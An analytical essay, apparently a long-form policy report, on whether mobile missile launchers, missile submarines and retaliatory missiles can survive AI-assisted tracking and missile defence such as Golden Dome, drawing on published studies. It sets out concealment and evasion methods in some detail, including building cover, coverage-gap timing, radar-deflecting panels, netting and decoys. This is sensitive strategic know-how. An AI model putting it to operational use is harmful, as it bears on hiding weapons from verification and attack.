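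Li examined a constellation of 21 such satellites that the United States was then planning to field from about 2015. Their radar would have picked out moving vehicles by the small shift in the echo's frequency when a vehicle moves towards or away from the satellite. Each satellite could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next one took over. Li found three fairly simple ways for a launcher to escape.

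- **Cover.** A three-storey building 3 metres from the launcher blocks the view of any satellite less than 51 degrees above the horizon on that side. Above 70 degrees, echoes from the ground swamp the radar. Li put the chance of detection on such a road at less than one in four, and at almost nothing on a road with trees along both sides.
- **Turns.** A launcher moving across the satellite's line of sight produces almost no frequency shift. At 20 km/h it can vanish for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres. If this happens at a busy junction, the radar can't tell which of the vehicles that reappear is the launcher.
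- **Flat panels.** A box of flat, slightly tilted panels around the launcher would deflect most of the radar's energy away from the satellite. Cutting the echo to a fifth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Cutting it to a fiftieth would raise the number to 200, and at the theoretical limit the attacker would need 2,139.

Better AI would weaken the second method more than the others. A program could compare the vehicles leaving the junction with earlier images and perhaps recover the track. Trees and panels keep the signal from reaching the satellite, so a program has much less to work with. However, Li's figures for the panels come from geometry, and the front of a real truck would be harder to shield than the sides.

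The launcher's size helps too. Working from photographs, Li estimated that the DF-31 and its vehicle weigh nearly 56 tonnes and are 18 metres long, about the most that Chinese rules allow on standard roads. Li suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to keep the system this small and light. In the 1980s the Soviet Union went further and, according to Fetter and Sankaran, worked on a missile launcher that looked from the outside like an ordinary articulated lorry.

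### What complete coverage would cost

In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied several designs for a military space radar. Fetter and Sankaran report its figures for the most capable one, which had 21 satellites and would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. To photograph a given area at one-metre resolution 75 per cent of the time, the United States would have needed 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost roughly a billion dollars.

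Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has built some that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran also note that these small radars survey about one-hundredth as much area as those in the CBO study. A hundred of them would cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so covering the same area with them would save half the money at best. Their main advantage is that hundreds of satellites would pass over more often and view each road from more angles, which would make trees and buildings less reliable as cover.

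*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, contains the most detailed public model. MacDonald simulated different satellite constellations, estimated how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow, and calculated how many warheads would cover the resulting areas. Tracking required at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. MacDonald found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat even that system. Satellites have become cheaper since 2021, which weakens the argument from cost much more than the argument from countermeasures.

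Lieber and Press (2017) were more pessimistic about the launchers' chances. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a plan for research on this question, criticises their analysis for suggesting that fairly few satellites could track mobile missiles. The 21-satellite constellation they examined left significant gaps in coverage, and a defender can predict when the gaps will occur because satellites follow known orbits.

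A launcher that moves only during gaps in satellite coverage and hides in between becomes harder to find with each gap. With gaps of 20 minutes and a speed of 60 km/h, it can be up to 20 km away after one gap and 60 km away after three. The search area grows from 1,257 to about 11,300 square kilometres, even if satellite coverage of the roads is perfect the rest of the time. The attacker can rule out some routes but can't locate the launcher again until it comes into view.

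MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together and reached a similar conclusion. Earlier scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. MacDonald argued that mobile missiles can easily survive today if crews make simple changes in how they operate, and that technical countermeasures, some already deployed, could protect the missiles into the near future.

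That optimism assumes that only radar can watch a large area at night and through cloud, so that defeating the radar defeats the whole system. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects the tracking to come from many sources at once, including hacked security cameras, mobile phones, drones and informants. No single source would be enough, but AI could direct them all and combine what they collect. Hacked traffic cameras can work under cloud, and they have no orbital schedule that the defender could use to time its movements.

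A defender can ban phones from its convoys and switch off cameras along their routes, although a row of cameras going dark would be a clue to the route. It also has to know which of its networks a rival has broken into. MacDonald's case seems strong against satellites alone, but it is weaker for a country full of cameras and phones, because the attacker may be using them to watch the roads.

### Which side can respond faster

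The studies rarely say how long each measure would take to field, so most of the times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to field | Basis for the estimate | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defender:* netting over roads | Weeks to months | Nets over roads in Ukraine | Very little |
| *Defender:* changed timing | Days to weeks | Predictable orbits (Stanton Foundation) | A little, in planning |
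| *Defender:* faster driving | Days, or years for new vehicles | Road and vehicle speed limits (Li) | A little, in vehicle design |
| *Defender:* tunnels | Years | Ordinary tunnel construction | A little, in planning |
| *Defender:* radar jamming | Weeks to months | Cheap or existing jammers (Stanton Foundation) | Yes, in adapting to new radars |
| *Attacker:* new radar satellites | Several years | Ten years planned for an American system begun in 1998 (Li); faster launches since | Yes in design, less in building and launching |
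| *Attacker:* more frequent passes | Hours by redirecting satellites, years by adding them | Commercial imaging fleets (Fetter and Sankaran) | Yes in scheduling, less in construction |
| *Attacker:* better image analysis | Months | Works on images already collected (80,000 Hours) | Yes, more than anything else here |

Wire netting is quick and cheap to put up compared with the satellites it is meant to defeat. Li's radar used wavelengths of a few centimetres, so a mesh with much smaller holes would block most of the signal. The covered stretch has to be longer than about 6 km, or include junctions from which several vehicles can leave unseen. If the attacker sees a launcher drive under only 1 km of netting and not come out, one of Li's warheads can destroy everything beneath it. Longer netting takes a lot of wire, but it is still far easier to build than a satellite programme.

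Launchers can avoid satellites by moving during gaps in coverage, but only if the gaps are long enough to reach the next hiding place. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h between hiding places 10 km apart needs a gap of 15 minutes. If the attacker adds satellites until the longest gap is five minutes, the hiding places can be no more than about 3.3 km apart. The defender then needs roughly three times as many hiding places along the same road. It can probably prepare bridges, sheds and short tunnels faster than the attacker can triple its constellation. If the attacker closes the gaps completely, timing no longer helps.

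The attacker is getting closer to that point with cameras than with radar. Fetter and Sankaran describe a commercial fleet of 21 satellites that could photograph a given place six times a day on average, and whose owner plans to raise that to as many as 30 times a day. In clear daylight, this would cut the average interval between photographs from four hours to 48 minutes and the search area to a twenty-fifth. China is also building up its ability to follow mobile targets from space, and has launched more than 400 satellites in two years. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats the survival of American mobile missile launchers there as an open question.

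Driving faster is a poor answer to better image analysis. In the earlier example, AI cut the time from image to impact from 44 minutes to 15. To restore the original search area, the launcher would have to drive at 117 km/h instead of 40. Li thought even 90 km/h would be technically challenging for a mobile missile, and Winter-Levy pointed out that higher speeds cause more accidents. A fast launcher is also easier to spot on radar that looks for movement. Better image analysis therefore gives the attacker an advantage, but only once, because any further time savings would have to come from shortening the missile's flight.

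Tunnels can hide a launcher from every satellite, but they take years to dig and the work is hard to conceal. The attacker can also watch the entrances or try to block them. Jamming is much quicker and can blind a radar over a region without revealing exactly where the launchers are, but the attacker can infer that something there may be worth hiding. Lalwani suggested that in a crisis a defender could attack the satellites and move its launchers during the resulting gaps in coverage, but considered this provocative and unlikely in peacetime.

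The attacker can respond faster than the defender where better software is enough, but more slowly where it needs new satellites. The defender may not learn that the software has improved, so its crews are safer if they constantly vary their routes and timing.

### Launchers that are still in garrison

Nets and careful timing don't protect a launcher parked in its garrison, the permanent base where it spends peacetime. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* makes this objection about China, whose garrisons it judges highly vulnerable. It estimates that very few of China's mobile intercontinental missiles would survive a surprise American attack, and that if China had put the force on high alert first, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive an attack in the 2030s.

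Thirty 425-kiloton warheads come to about 17 equivalent megatons, which is within the range where Glaser and Fetter think meaningful damage limitation begins. Bundy would have considered them far more than enough for deterrence. The estimate adapts a model by Wu Riqiang, who found in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu inferred that China needs very little certainty of retaliation to feel that it can deter an attack.

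Recent fighting gives the objection some support. During its 2025 campaign against Iran, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of the Iranian force, after years of intelligence work that included smuggling drones into the country. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next ones. Israel did much better than the coalition did against Iraq in 1991, but a disarming nuclear strike that left two thirds of the launchers intact would be a failure. Such a hunt also requires control of the air, which CSIS doubts the United States could count on over China.

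A defender could disperse its launchers when a crisis begins, but the move itself is dangerous. Bracken wrote in 2020 that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to protect them from. Fetter and Sankaran add that an attacker that spots the preparations may see a last chance to strike while the launchers are still together. AI increases this danger because software can recognise unusual activity at a garrison within minutes, while crews still need time to load up and drive away.

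Li proposes relocating a few launchers at a time during peacetime, under cloud and on well-covered roads, and leaving them hidden at new sites. The launchers would travel without nuclear warheads, which small vehicles would bring from storage when needed. This avoids much of the risk of higher alert and doesn't look like preparation for war. But the warheads would also have to survive the attack and then reach the missiles over damaged roads.

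The number of launchers already outside the garrison matters as much as how well they hide. Suppose a defender has 100 launchers and keeps ten in the field, and a surprise attack destroys everything in garrison. If each launcher in the field has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, five survive on average. Raising that chance to 90 per cent through better concealment would save nine. Keeping 20 in the field without better concealment would save ten, and the defender could do that with the launchers it already has.

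## Submarines: protection against detection

A missile submarine on patrol can stay hidden underwater for months. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects ways of protecting such submarines to improve faster than ways of threatening them (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). He concludes that the United States, Russia and China can all rely on their submarines for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond.

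His first main reason is that an attacker has to detect, identify and track a submarine, and the defender can interfere at every stage. His second is that new sensors and underwater drones work better close to home than on the far side of an ocean, which helps a defender that keeps its submarines nearby. Neither reason applies to a submarine in port, which satellites can photograph.

### Weak sounds in a noisy sea

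Passive sonar detects the sounds a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, but a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. An attacker that wants to stay hidden therefore has to rely on passive sonar.

Sonar software checks thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound comes from a submarine. At a million checks an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 gives the crew ten false alarms an hour. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss faint submarines. Longer rows of microphones and longer listening times help with both problems, but long rows are awkward to tow, and changes in the sea make a sound lose its regular pattern over time and distance.

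Tracking software joins individual detections into paths, and enough false alarms will produce convincing paths for submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program fails even with unlimited computing power. This limits what AI can do, but the limit is different for every system, so the theory doesn't show how much today's sonar can still improve.

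The distance at which a submarine can be heard depends heavily on the water. Near the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. Stefanick notes that such variations can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work on quieter submarines. The sea is also getting harder to listen in. Shipping noise in the Barents Sea, north of Russia and Norway, has recently grown about tenfold per decade, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it studied as the oceans warm.

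### Which new technologies help the searcher

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies most often cited in predictions that submarines will no longer be able to hide: quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space, advanced acoustic sensors and lidar, which measures reflected laser light. Of these, only AI applied to passive sonar signals improved detection.

He explained why the others fall short in a seminar on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a ballistic-missile submarine). Quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today. Lidar and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future.

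Stefanick's figures help to explain these verdicts. A lidar satellite would need to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass. Clouds would block the laser, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Satellite radar penetrates cloud and can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine causes at the surface, but the chance drops sharply if the submarine is deep and slow, as missile submarines are on patrol.

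Magnetic sensors are harder to rule out as a threat. They can detect a submarine's steel hull at about one kilometre, and some people claim that quantum versions could reach six. Because the signal weakens with the cube of the distance, a sensor at six kilometres would have to pick up a signal 216 times fainter, and natural disturbances and cheap magnetic decoys would then become serious problems. If quantum sensors did reach six kilometres, an aircraft flying at 400 km/h could sweep 4,800 square kilometres an hour. It would still need to fly freely over the submarine's patrol area, which is difficult near a defended coast.

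AI helps with passive sonar because much of the difficulty is separating faint sounds from noise. Sanchez describes the advances shown in the unclassified literature as "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary", and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Even an evolutionary gain could help an attacker with enough time, as a simple search calculation shows.

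### How long a search takes

Stefanick works through an example of a search that greatly favours the attacker. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate region of 600,000 square kilometres. The attacker knows the regions and sends two attack submarines to search each one. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h, detects anything within 10 km and never has a false alarm.

Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour, so it would find a stationary target within 63 days. A moving submarine may wander into water that the hunters have already searched, which changes the chance of finding it to

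1 − e^(−area swept / area of the region)

After 60 days, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five boats, rising to 77 per cent after 180 days.

Suppose AI lets the hunters detect a sound half as strong as before. If sound spreads freely in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the detection range grows from 10 km to about 14 km. The chance of finding all five boats in 60 days rises from about 10 to 23 per cent. Software that could detect a sound a quarter as strong would double the range and raise the chance to 45 per cent. The defender could cancel the first gain by halving the strength of the sound its submarines make, but that may take years of engineering, while the attacker can install the software in port.

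An attacker has to keep track of each submarine it finds until it has found all the others. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. The hunter works out the distance by manoeuvring, and for that it needs to move faster than its target while staying quiet. American submarines could do this against Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

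The defender can also disrupt the search. If decoys cause a false contact after every 20 hours of searching, and each takes ten hours to investigate, a 60-day search becomes a 90-day search. A recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker is especially convincing in shallow water, which removes the high frequencies that might distinguish it from a real boat. Russia's Surrogat is a large underwater drone with an advertised range of more than 1,400 km. Its maker says it can imitate a submarine, but nobody outside Russia knows how well it works.

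### The advantage of home waters

While an attack submarine searches for a missile submarine, the defender's sensors are searching for the attack submarine. If both searches are random, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

D / (D + H)

where D is the rate at which the defender would find the hunter and H is the rate at which the hunter would find its target. With equal rates the chance is 50 per cent. A defender that installs four times as many sensors raises it to 80 per cent. AI software that doubled both rates would leave the chance at 80 per cent, but the first detection would come twice as soon.

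A defender can install sensors much more easily near its own coast. It can run cables to shore, recharge drones at underwater stations and use active sonar without worrying about giving itself away. It can also train its software on years of recordings from the same stretch of sea, with its own vessels correctly labelled. The attacker has to work from a distance and keep its machines hidden while they listen and communicate.

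Even if a hunter finds a missile submarine, the defender can use the boat as bait by sailing it through an area full of sensors, which detect whatever is following it. During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts called this "delousing".

Drones would find it particularly hard to follow submarines across an open ocean. Most lack the endurance for a whole patrol, so one drone would have to hand the submarine over to the next. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 km and that they must cover ten million square kilometres. With one drone every 10 km, the attacker would need about 100,000, plus many more in transit or repair. He considers 10 km generous because a signal that carried that far would have to be so loud that the submarine might hear it. At 5 km, the attacker would need 400,000 drones. Better autonomy and larger batteries would do little to reduce these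 numbers, because the spacing depends on the short range of quiet underwater communication.

### Three different navies

These arguments do not apply equally to the three countries. The United States benefits most from the difficulty of hearing faint sounds, because its Ohio-class boats are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. They can also patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. In a search area ten times larger than the one in the example, a similar force would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of finding five boats in 60 days, so the United States has little need to disrupt such a search.

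The United States gets little protection from home waters except when its submarines leave or return to port. If someone found a reliable way to detect quiet submarines in the open ocean, American submarines would have no protective network around their patrol areas. Stefanick suggests that the United States could build such defences near its bases, but says this would require a significant cultural shift.

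Russia keeps its missile submarines in "bastions", protected seas near its coast. Its newer submarines may be approaching American levels of quietness, so the limits of acoustic detection now protect Russia much more than they protected the Soviet Union. Russia is also installing seabed sensors and developing decoys. But its northern bases are close to Norway, and since Finland joined NATO, the most sensitive of them lie within 200 km of NATO territory. The bastions protect Russia's submarines less if its rivals can watch the exits from nearby.

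China depends most on the advantage of home waters because its submarine fleet has probably been the noisiest of the three. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Jin class was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources have described the boats as quieter than the American assessment suggests, and newer versions have improved. China can spend heavily on protection, and in 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network.

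Michael Horowitz's February 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes a more ambitious Chinese project to link sensors from the seabed to space and use AI to combine their data. Much of it is still in research and prototyping. Horowitz expects geography to help China build the network near its coast, but doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult.

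Russia and China also benefit because the United States has few attack submarines to hunt their missile submarines. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Sending ten against Russia's missile submarines and ten against China's would use 40 per cent of the fleet, and a larger share of the boats not under repair. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would want the same submarines to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers. AI won't increase their number quickly, although drones might take over some of their work.

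### The case that protection will fall behind

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). They judged that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They concluded that progress in hiding submarines would only reduce the probability of detection from "very likely" to "likely", and that avoiding detection may therefore be impossible.

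The study began with a two-day workshop in May 2019. The participants listed broad developments that could affect detection, such as better underwater communication and autonomous vehicles. They then judged how strongly each would influence the others, using terms such as "likely", which meant a probability of about 75 per cent. Software developed for intelligence analysts combined these judgements into an overall assessment. The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the result is still expert opinion and doesn't show that any particular sensor would work.

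Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects such as submarines in it. A disarming strike requires more than detection, because the attacker must track every boat continuously. Norman Friedman, a naval historian writing in the same Australian series, expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable.

Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Stefanick's detailed argument runs to about 2045, while the Australian study covers the 2050s. Both could be right, in which case a submarine that enters service in the 2030s and serves for 40 years could become easier to detect while still in service.

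Other forecasts put the change much earlier. Asia Times reports a prediction by David Stupples, an engineering professor at City St George's in London, that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. An article from his university describes a combination of intelligent patrol vessels, radar satellites and better magnetic sensors. Chinese articles go further, claiming that a sensor network could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI point out that this would take many connected layers of sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. Rivals get very few chances to collect such data on American missile submarines.

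Laurel Baker (2024) makes a stronger argument for the attacker in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*. Baker argues that navies will always be able to develop new countermeasures faster for underwater drones than for crewed submarines, because drones are cheaper and can take on a wider range of missions. If a navy introduced a new hunting drone every three years, a submarine that served for 40 years would face 13 generations of drones.

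China's progress supports the point about speed. In 2019 it unveiled a surveillance drone about 5 metres long. By autumn 2025 it was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea, with a claimed range of 18,500 km. By comparison, the first of the new American missile submarines has been under construction since 2020.

The defender can build drones too. A fairer comparison would set the attacker's hunting drones against the defender's decoys, patrol drones and seabed sensors, since both sides can update this equipment on a similar timescale. The defender's machines also have an easier job, because they can make noise, return to shore and carry less fuel. Baker acknowledges that hunting drones still need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar. Long-range drones can use diesel engines, but these are noisy. Stefanick expects that a nuclear-powered drone quiet enough to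 follow a missile submarine would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine and be less capable.

The drone argument is therefore strongest against a country whose submarines operate alone. The United States operates this way more than Russia or China does, although its submarines also have far more ocean to hide in.

### What an existing submarine can change

A defender can change a good deal without building a new class of submarine. The times below are rough estimates.

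| Change | Where the defender makes it | Time | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed, new routes | Existing boat | Days to weeks | A little, in planning |
| Escorts that look for followers | Other ships and aircraft | Weeks, if they are available | A little |
| Better sonar software | Existing boat, in port | Months | Yes, more than anything else here |
| Decoys | Separate drones | Months to a few years | Yes in design, less in construction |
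| Seabed sensors | Home waters | Years | Mostly in analysing the data |
| Repairs and sound-absorbing coatings | Existing boat, in dock | Months to years | A little |
| Quieter engines and propulsion | Usually a new class | More than a decade | Yes in design, less in construction |
| Longer-range missiles | New missile, and often a new class | About a decade | Yes in design, less in testing |

A Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, a 250 km passage between Japanese islands that leads to the Pacific, shows both the value and the limits of changing how a submarine operates. It estimated that a large American seabed array could detect a fast submarine by its overall noise from 50 to 89 km away, but a slow one from only 5 to 52 km. The United States could cover the strait with three arrays if each had a range of 50 km, but would need 25 if the range were 5 km.

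Slowing down helped less when the array was used to detect the steady tones that machinery produces. The array could then detect a slow submarine at 30 to 63 km, so five arrays would be enough even at the shortest range. The crew can't remove those tones by changing speed. Removing them requires well-maintained machinery, and perhaps quieter machinery that won't fit into the existing hull.

Stefanick expects maintenance and small updates to matter more over the next 20 years than major new designs. Submarines are already so quiet, and the sea so noisy, that further quieting brings smaller benefits. This helps defenders, because AI can help with maintenance, such as diagnosing a worn bearing, sooner than it can help build a shipyard for new submarines.

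A detection method that didn't depend on sound would be much more dangerous. A missile submarine is about 170 metres long and leaves a wake however quiet its engines are. If AI found a reliable trace of that wake in satellite images, the defender could send its boats deeper, slow them down or move them into protected waters. Building a new class might help little, because changing the shape of the hull reduces the wake only marginally.

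### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The United States tracked many Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) use declassified documents and naval histories to argue that outside experts greatly underestimated this effort.

Geography helped the Americans at first. Early Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that boats from the main northern bases had to sail into the Atlantic to threaten the United States. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States and its allies could wait for them.

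The Americans also exploited the way sound travels in deep water. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend back towards the layer where they travel slowest, so they can follow it for hundreds of miles without losing much clarity. The United States listened to this layer through networks of underwater microphones known as SOSUS.

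The navy could use SOSUS to locate a Soviet submarine roughly. An attack submarine would then intercept the Soviet boat and follow it, sometimes for its entire Atlantic patrol. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970. They were most successful against the Soviet Hotel and Yankee classes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which some have called the "happy time" of the American submarine force.

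The Soviet Union's most effective response to American submarine tracking was a longer-range missile. New Delta-class submarines could strike the United States from waters close to the Soviet coast, so they no longer had to pass the Allied barriers. Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them there, and the water was too shallow for the deep sound layer that SOSUS relied on. The first Delta entered service in 1972, about five years after the first Yankee. Longer range had other advantages, so it isn't clear how far American tracking prompted the change.

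Making Soviet submarines quieter took roughly 17 years, more than three times as long as the move to protected waters, although both required new submarines. The count starts in 1967, when a spy ring inside the US Navy began passing secrets to Moscow and helped to reveal how well the Americans could hear Soviet boats. It ends in 1984, when the Akula, an attack submarine about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, entered service. The older Yankees stayed in service for years after the first Delta appeared, so part of the fleet remained exposed.

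The Americans adapted to the bastions. Their attack submarines could still try to pick up a Delta as it left port, which required skill and nerve but no new equipment. In the 1980s the navy added ships that towed long rows of microphones closer to the Soviet coast. The first of these ships entered service about 12 years after the first Delta. The navy also developed portable listening networks that it could place quickly around the bastions. American submarines reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed much about when and how Soviet boats patrolled.

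By the mid-1980s, Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, believed he knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. He later said he had felt "very comfortable" that the navy could do "something quite serious" to them at short notice.

Some civilian experts had thought this impossible, including the physicist Richard Garwin, who called it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly follow a whole fleet for long. That is a reason for caution about Stefanick and Sanchez too, since a government would be very unlikely to reveal a successful tracking programme. However, the earlier American advantage had specific causes, including the Soviet boats' noise and short-range missiles, and the United States is unlikely to have all of them again against Russia or China.

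During the Cold War, the United States could improve its tracking with better sensors, intelligence and tactics while using submarines it already had, but the Soviet Union had to build new classes to escape. Protecting the bastions also tied down much of the Soviet navy. Yet longer-range Soviet missiles forced the United States to start tracking again in more difficult waters, so the Soviet Union regained some of its security before it learned to build submarines as quiet as American ones.

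The American advantage never became a proven ability to disarm the Soviet Union. Long and Green distinguish good intelligence from a successful strike, and take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked at any particular time. Many American officers were confident they could destroy a substantial part of the submarine force, but a disarming strike would have had to sink every boat almost at once, without warning the rest of the Soviet forces.

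Even if the United States had destroyed every Soviet missile submarine, the Soviet Union would still have had its missiles on land. During the 1960s it built many more of these, put them in hardened silos and later fitted them with multiple warheads. Soviet forces had once needed hours to prepare a launch, but by the time American submarines were routinely following Soviet ones, they could launch the land-based missiles within minutes in a crisis.

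## New means of delivery against missile defence

An attacker with a strong missile defence can afford a less thorough first strike, as Pimpale points out. (Most writing on missile defence calls the state that fires the missiles the attacker. Here the shield belongs to the attacker, and the missiles flying at it are the defender's retaliation.)

After even a partly successful first strike, the retaliation may be disorganised. One submarine might get the order to fire, another might get it two hours later and a third might never get it. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) describes this "ragged retaliation" as one of several smaller attacks that some experts want American missile defence to stop. These smaller attacks can still be very large, since a single Russian submarine acting without authority could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads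 in total.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome was still largely secret in October 2026. Its leaders have said they will focus first on long-range missile attacks against American leaders and on attacks by countries such as North Korea. President Trump promised the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). The programme's director has estimated that it will cost $185 billion over ten years. Congress has approved about $24 billion, and the White House wants $15 billion a year for the next five years (The Fiscal Times, *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion*, 2026).

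The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reached its much higher figure of $1.2 trillion by estimating the cost of an example system, because the Pentagon had not defined the real one. It assumed that each interceptor satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years, so nearly 1,600 would need replacing every year (SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). The replacements alone would cost about $35 billion a year, more than twice what the White House has requested for the whole programme. Either the real plan has far fewer interceptors in orbit, or its managers expect to build them for much less.

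At the Falcon Heavy rocket's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching a one-tonne satellite costs $1.5 million, a small part of its $22 million cost. Some supporters say cheaper rockets make the programme affordable, an argument the Arms Control Association examines, but most of the saving would have to come from the satellite itself, where AI-assisted engineering might help.

Even the $1.2 trillion Golden Dome system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the CBO as saying that the system's strategic effect would depend on how capable an adversary thought it was and how the adversary responded.

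The United States now relies on 44 ground-based interceptors designed to hit warheads in space. Lamb and Grego (2025) write in *Golden Dome* that these have not been reliably effective even in carefully scripted tests. Both helped lead an American Physical Society study, which concluded that defences are unlikely within 15 years to be robust against anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. In 2024 Israel and its allies stopped 70 to 80 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles, but they had advance warning and the warheads were conventional. A defence that stopped 75 per cent of 60 nuclear warheads would let 15 through.

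### What a shield could do after a first strike

Suppose 20 of a defender's missiles survive and the defender launches them together. An orbital layer like the CBO's, which can engage ten missiles at once, destroys ten. If each of the other ten carries one warhead and the attacker fires four ground-based interceptors at each warhead, 44 interceptors are enough to engage them all.

With three warheads on each missile, 30 warheads get past the orbital layer and the attacker can engage only 11 of them. If the missiles also release four convincing decoys for every warhead, the attacker faces 150 objects and can still engage only 11. On average, about two of those will be warheads, so about 28 warheads will not be engaged.

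If the defender launched ten missiles now and ten a few hours later, fresh interceptors would probably have moved into place by the second launch, and the orbital layer could engage both groups. The surviving crews do much better if they fire together, which they can do only if their communications still work.

### Three minutes to hit a rising missile

Orbital interceptors are meant to hit a missile while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. Liquid-fuelled missiles burn for four to five minutes and solid-fuelled ones for about three. After detection and tracking, an interceptor may have only 100 to 200 seconds to reach the missile.

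Faster software would be valuable here. Suppose 150 seconds are available and operators spend 30 of them confirming that the launch is real, leaving 120 for the interceptor's flight. If AI confirmed the launch instantly, an interceptor flying at constant speed could reach 25 per cent farther and cover 56 per cent more area. The attacker would then need about a third fewer satellites, but would be firing without a human check.

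A defender could cancel that gain with missiles whose engines burn out 30 seconds sooner. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take at least 1,600 orbital interceptors, or 400 per missile. Stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles, which burn out sooner, would take about 40,000, or 4,000 per missile. The second estimate also covers more of the United States, so burn time explains only part of the difference. Russia and China already have many solid-fuelled missiles, but a country without them would need years to build some.

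### Telling warheads from decoys

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a very light decoy can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender has to tell them apart using radar and heat sensors. Lamb and Grego consider this problem unsolved. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could help by comparing data from many sensors, and might also predict flight paths faster and help engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors.

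The classifier has to learn from examples, and the best examples come from the rival's own test flights. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals have a strong incentive to obscure this data. They could leave their best decoys out of tests, or change how objects behave in tests so that the attacker's classifier learns the wrong patterns. The attacker can test the classifier on its own decoys, but these may not resemble the rival's.

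A classifier trained on the wrong examples can also be badly overconfident. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles on the ground, which was trained on images taken at an oblique angle. When it was given images from almost overhead, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. If a missile shield had the same fault and destroyed every warhead it recognised, a leader expecting three of 30 warheads to get through would face 22 or 23.

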